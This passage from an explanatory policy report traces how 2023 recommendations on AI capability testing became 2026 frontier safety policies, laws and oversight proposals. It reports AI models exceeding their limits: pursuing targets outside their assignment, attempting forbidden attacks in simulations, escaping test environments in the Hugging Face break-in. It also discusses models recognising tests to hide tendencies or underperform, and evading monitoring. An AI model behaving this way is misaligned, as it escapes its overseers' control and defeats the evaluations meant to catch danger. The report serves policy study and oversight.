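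Two tests of the same model can also give opposite results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both organisations had turned the cyber safeguards off. The scenarios differed, so both results may be correct. OpenAI modelled its test on a known incident, and Astra might have learned to avoid that mistake without becoming more restrained in general.

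A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this threatens company policies that depend on test results. A model that knows it is being tested could hide a bad tendency or deliberately underperform. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which could have learned to evade detection. This possibility makes Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test harder to interpret.

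### From test results to company rules

The 2023 report suggested that a worrying test result could trigger mandatory reporting and additional safety measures. Companies voluntarily committed to the safety measures in frontier safety policies. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, a month before CSET published its report. Chris Painter, who had attended the roundtable, went on to lead METR's policy work. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, he says a common answer to what the tests are for is to set thresholds that trigger information security requirements.

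METR compared twelve policies in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious gap, because a company that tests half-heartedly can miss that its model has crossed a threshold.

GPT-6 Astra shows how the trigger works in practice. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected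 that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts then tried it on a browser and an operating system. Those two are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra met the threshold, and it chose the cautious answer.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but in response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than a test result.

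This is evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while it had a product to sell. Outside testers are only a partial check. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no such veto over publication, though each could withdraw silently during the process. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls.

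A safety policy also binds only the company that adopts it. AISI found that two leading models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that small, a company that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders a few months to prepare.

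## The policy recommendations and what governments adopted

The roundtable report first recommended spreading AI expertise more evenly, especially into government. Only governments can make rules that bind every developer, and in 2023 few of them employed people who could judge whether a company had tested a model properly. The report's second recommendation was for governments and developers to use several concrete policy levers to prepare for the risks.

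CSET argued that the concentration of expertise in private companies hinders oversight, and that good tests require knowledge of both AI models and the subject being tested. A machine-learning engineer may know how to get the best out of a model but not which step in making a pathogen most amateurs fail at. A biologist in a national laboratory may know which step that is but not how to work with the model, and some of what the biologist knows may be secret.

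Several participants worried that industry carried too much of the responsibility for managing risk. CSET proposed a different balance, under which governments would need enough skill to describe and run evaluations themselves, even if outside organisations did much of the testing.

The policy levers fall into three groups. Some create visibility, mainly by having companies report what their models can do. Others define best practices, such as a standard way to test a model. The rest reward or enforce good behaviour through government contracts, industry certificates or reduced liability. The groups depend on each other, since a regulator can't easily compare two companies' reports if their tests differ, and a purchasing rule needs an agreed test to refer to. CSET hedged on whether testing and reporting should be mandatory, saying governments should "encourage—or perhaps require" companies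 to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities.

### Expertise in government

Britain did the most to carry out the first recommendation, though it had started before the roundtable met. The government set up a taskforce in spring 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are very close to what the participants had in mind. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

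US policy has been less steady. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. National security officials are to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and help choose "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, with both processes taking place inside government. The Federation of American Scientists'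 *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for independent assessment and published criteria for the partners. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well officials test the models.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Officials would first need to measure how much of a company's research is already automated, which is harder than checking whether a model can hack a network.

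### Reporting duties

Biden's executive order required what the report had said governments should "perhaps require". It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. A later president could revoke the order, and the requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

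Legislation has proved more durable. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require the largest developers to report serious incidents, though on different terms:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties fall on | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same group as in California |
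| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $300 million in Europe, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than the company's revenue for one hour. The American laws probably work more through publicity than through fines, since both make companies publish their safety frameworks, which lets journalists, investors and courts compare a company's conduct with its promises.

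Congress could still override the state laws. A June House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, while combining a legal duty of care for AI firms with federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, however, there were three serious federal proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

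Someone has to check the reports even where reporting is compulsory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds that countries have laid foundations but still have significant gaps in evaluation, verification and accountability.

### Testing, certificates and contracts

Third-party testing has grown a great deal since 2023, mostly through private agreements. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits. A White House task force then gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

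An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in finance. CSET's point about keeping expertise inside government is therefore very important, because officials who can rerun a test can catch an auditor who was too lenient.

Two of the three federal proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. The third, a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle would grow about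 fourteenfold in that time.

No US or EU law yet requires the industry certificate that CSET suggested for frontier systems. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes how the US's Executive Order 14409 instead creates a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Yet in mid-June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all users for about two weeks. In *Fable and Mythos are back*, Kahn (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along. The MONITOR Act would put a licensing requirement into law.

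Procurement has produced the fewest results of these policy tools, and no government has yet used it much to address dangerous capabilities. A government that buys a lot of software can refuse to buy from companies that skip safety tests, without needing a new law. The US has shown that procurement can influence AI, but it did so for another purpose. A July 2025 order told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

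### Disclosing flaws

The participants also discussed a comparison with computer security. PNNL describes a proposal to copy the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and says that companies in that process have an incentive to disclose flaws because they face no liability for doing so.

When a US agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or police work. Under the VEP, officials from several agencies weigh these interests and decide. The process covers what the government does with flaws it knows about and doesn't protect companies from lawsuits. PNNL's description instead fits arrangements such as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies that shared information about cyber threats. Like PNNL, CSET's executive summary proposes reduced liability for companies that disclose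 responsibly, but it doesn't mention the VEP.

PNNL acknowledges the limit of both comparisons, which is that nobody knows how to patch an AI system as one patches software. An ordinary software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and a programmer can rewrite them, test the result and send out an update that stops the old attack. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. If someone finds a phrase that makes the model explain how to build a weapon, the developer can train it to refuse that phrase, but a reworded request may still succeed, and the extra training may make the model worse at something else. Filters around the model help, but attackers can look for ways past those too. A developer that has published the model for download also cannot recall the copies.

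In July 2022, CSET held a workshop with Stanford on how weaknesses in AI systems compare with ordinary software flaws. CSET (2023) wrote up the workshop a few months before the roundtable.

Responsible disclosure normally gives the maker time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. If no reliable fix exists, keeping the flaw secret for long mostly protects the company's reputation, while publishing it early helps attackers. Reporting it privately to a regulator and other developers reduces both problems. They can add filters, limit access or watch for the attack, even if none of them can repair the model.

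People who report flaws in AI models still have uneven protection. Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers who find ways around a model's safeguards face legal risk, restrictive non-disclosure agreements and different procedures at every company. Developers also rate the severity of these findings themselves, on scales that don't match. Anthropic has begun working with the US government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale. Kahn notes that OpenAI was not in the initial group.

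Lawmakers, however, are moving to increase developers' liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A law could combine the two ideas by holding a company responsible for the damage but reducing the penalty if it reported the problem promptly. Without that reduction, the company's lawyers will probably advise it to write down as little as possible.

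### Crisis plans and shared warnings

CSET's handout also recommended crisis plans for AI accidents and clear protocols for warning the authorities and other developers. This work has started late. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews the emergency provisions in Chinese regulation, other countries' laws and voluntary industry standards, and suggests ways to extend them. The Future Society (2026) addressed preparation for serious AI incidents after an expert workshop with the OECD in November 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

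A plan also has to state what evidence will stop an experiment. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on the break-in, which says the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May 2026 and let the evaluation run. The company had the information but lacked a rule for when to halt, or the will to apply one. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to order a halt almost as soon as the bill became law.

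Information sharing between developers is mostly voluntary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Executive Order 14409 adds a government clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Such arrangements are harder to maintain when the information is commercially valuable, as when a company discovers that its model has a dangerous capability no rival's model has.

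### Did the report influence any of this?

Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas* makes the clearest documented use of the report. It cites the report, refers to a table of levers from the roundtable, and repeats the suggestions about procurement, certification and liability. Google DeepMind co-hosted the roundtable, so this is weak evidence of the report's reach.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) sets out how developers could disclose safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, which is close to CSET's first group of levers. It quotes Toner on the need to know "when and how" AI fails, but the quotation comes from a 2021 report she wrote with Zachary Arnold. Toner had argued for reporting two years before the roundtable, so a later author could have taken the idea from her earlier work instead.

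Any influence the report had on governments more plausibly came through people than through citations. Toner testified to a Senate committee in September 2024 and now runs CSET, and Painter has led METR's policy work. But both worked on these questions before July 2023, and nobody can separate what they learned at one online meeting from the rest of what they know.

Similar content is even weaker evidence of influence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommended transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, and SB 53 drew on it. These recommendations clearly resemble CSET's levers, but none of the California report's three leaders, two lead writers or five senior advisers attended the roundtable, and the ideas were widespread by 2025.

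The report's recommendations were fairly common even in July 2023. Five days before the roundtable, Schuett and Anderljung (2023) proposed compulsory reporting of large training runs in *Response to the OSTP Request for Information*. CNAS (2023) told the White House that month to focus on safety measures for highly capable models, and urged Congress to consider whether liability law was adequate. *Frontier AI Regulation* made much the same recommendations. Biden's order was already imminent when CSET announced its report, so the report came too late to have had much effect on the order.

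### Models used inside companies

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, a 2026 article for *Fortune*, Toner argues that governments scrutinize AI models too late. She points out that US safety testing focuses on a model's public release, but companies use their most advanced models internally well before then. The Hugging Face break-in, which mostly involved a model OpenAI did not intend to release, became known only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

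She compares AI development to industries where the work itself is dangerous. Regulators inspect laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, whether or not those laboratories sell anything. She suggests starting by running the existing pre-release tests on the best model inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. Later steps could include rules for reporting incidents and resident examiners, like the regulators who work inside major banks.

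Toner writes that no current policy would have required OpenAI to tell even the government about the attack. This is broadly right, though California's SB 53 leaves some room for argument. It counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could try to argue that the agents' conduct qualifies. The law also requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The gap is wider in Europe, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market. Constantin reports that they may not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

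As written, the 2023 levers could have covered unreleased models. CSET wanted companies to test "their systems" and report dangerous capabilities, with no mention of release, and *Pathways & Ideas* describes the roundtable's table as showing levers at different stages of development. Officials might have learned from such a reporting duty that OpenAI had a model with exceptional hacking skill, but they would not have learned that the company was running tens of thousands of copies with a shared software store and weak isolation. To reveal this, the duty would have to cover how a company uses a model as well as what the model can do, and neither the executive summary nor the handout makes this distinction.

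Others now want to go further than Toner's quarterly tests. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that badly designed experiments that summer also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the US. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research itself. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deploys a model internally, and would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

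### The case against heavier duties

Every test, report and audit takes money and skilled staff, and small companies have less of both. Concern about this burden has already shaped the laws. A $500 million revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the main duties in California's law, though a small company can also build a dangerous model, particularly if computing gets cheaper. Toner's proposal adds relatively little cost because it reuses tests that companies already run. Resident examiners would cost more, and the government would have to compete with companies to hire them from a small pool of experts.

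Regulatory capture, which Toner and Fist warned of in 2023, is a harder problem because officials need the large developers' knowledge to write the rules. But voluntary schemes are open to capture too. Pillsbury notes that Trump's order was reportedly edited to meet industry concerns, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes the companies reviewing the resulting framework in August. The best defence is officials who understand the subject well enough to disagree with the companies, which supports CSET's first recommendation.

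A government can also misuse the power to block a model. Kahn argues that the two-week shutdown of Mythos and Fable did lasting damage because customers, especially in Europe, learned that an American model could suddenly become unavailable. Some businesses began to consider models they could download and run themselves, the best of which are Chinese. Strict American rules may reduce safety overall if they push users towards models that American regulators cannot control. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address some of these problems, but would not make foreign developers comply.

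Finally, some critics, including the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, say that the risks are too uncertain to justify regulation. A reply in Lawfare points out that regulators have long dealt with dangers whose exact probability nobody knew. The reply is most convincing for reporting duties and tests, since these produce the evidence that the critics say is missing. A licence or a cap on capabilities needs stronger justification, because a mistaken one could delay useful medical or defensive work for years.
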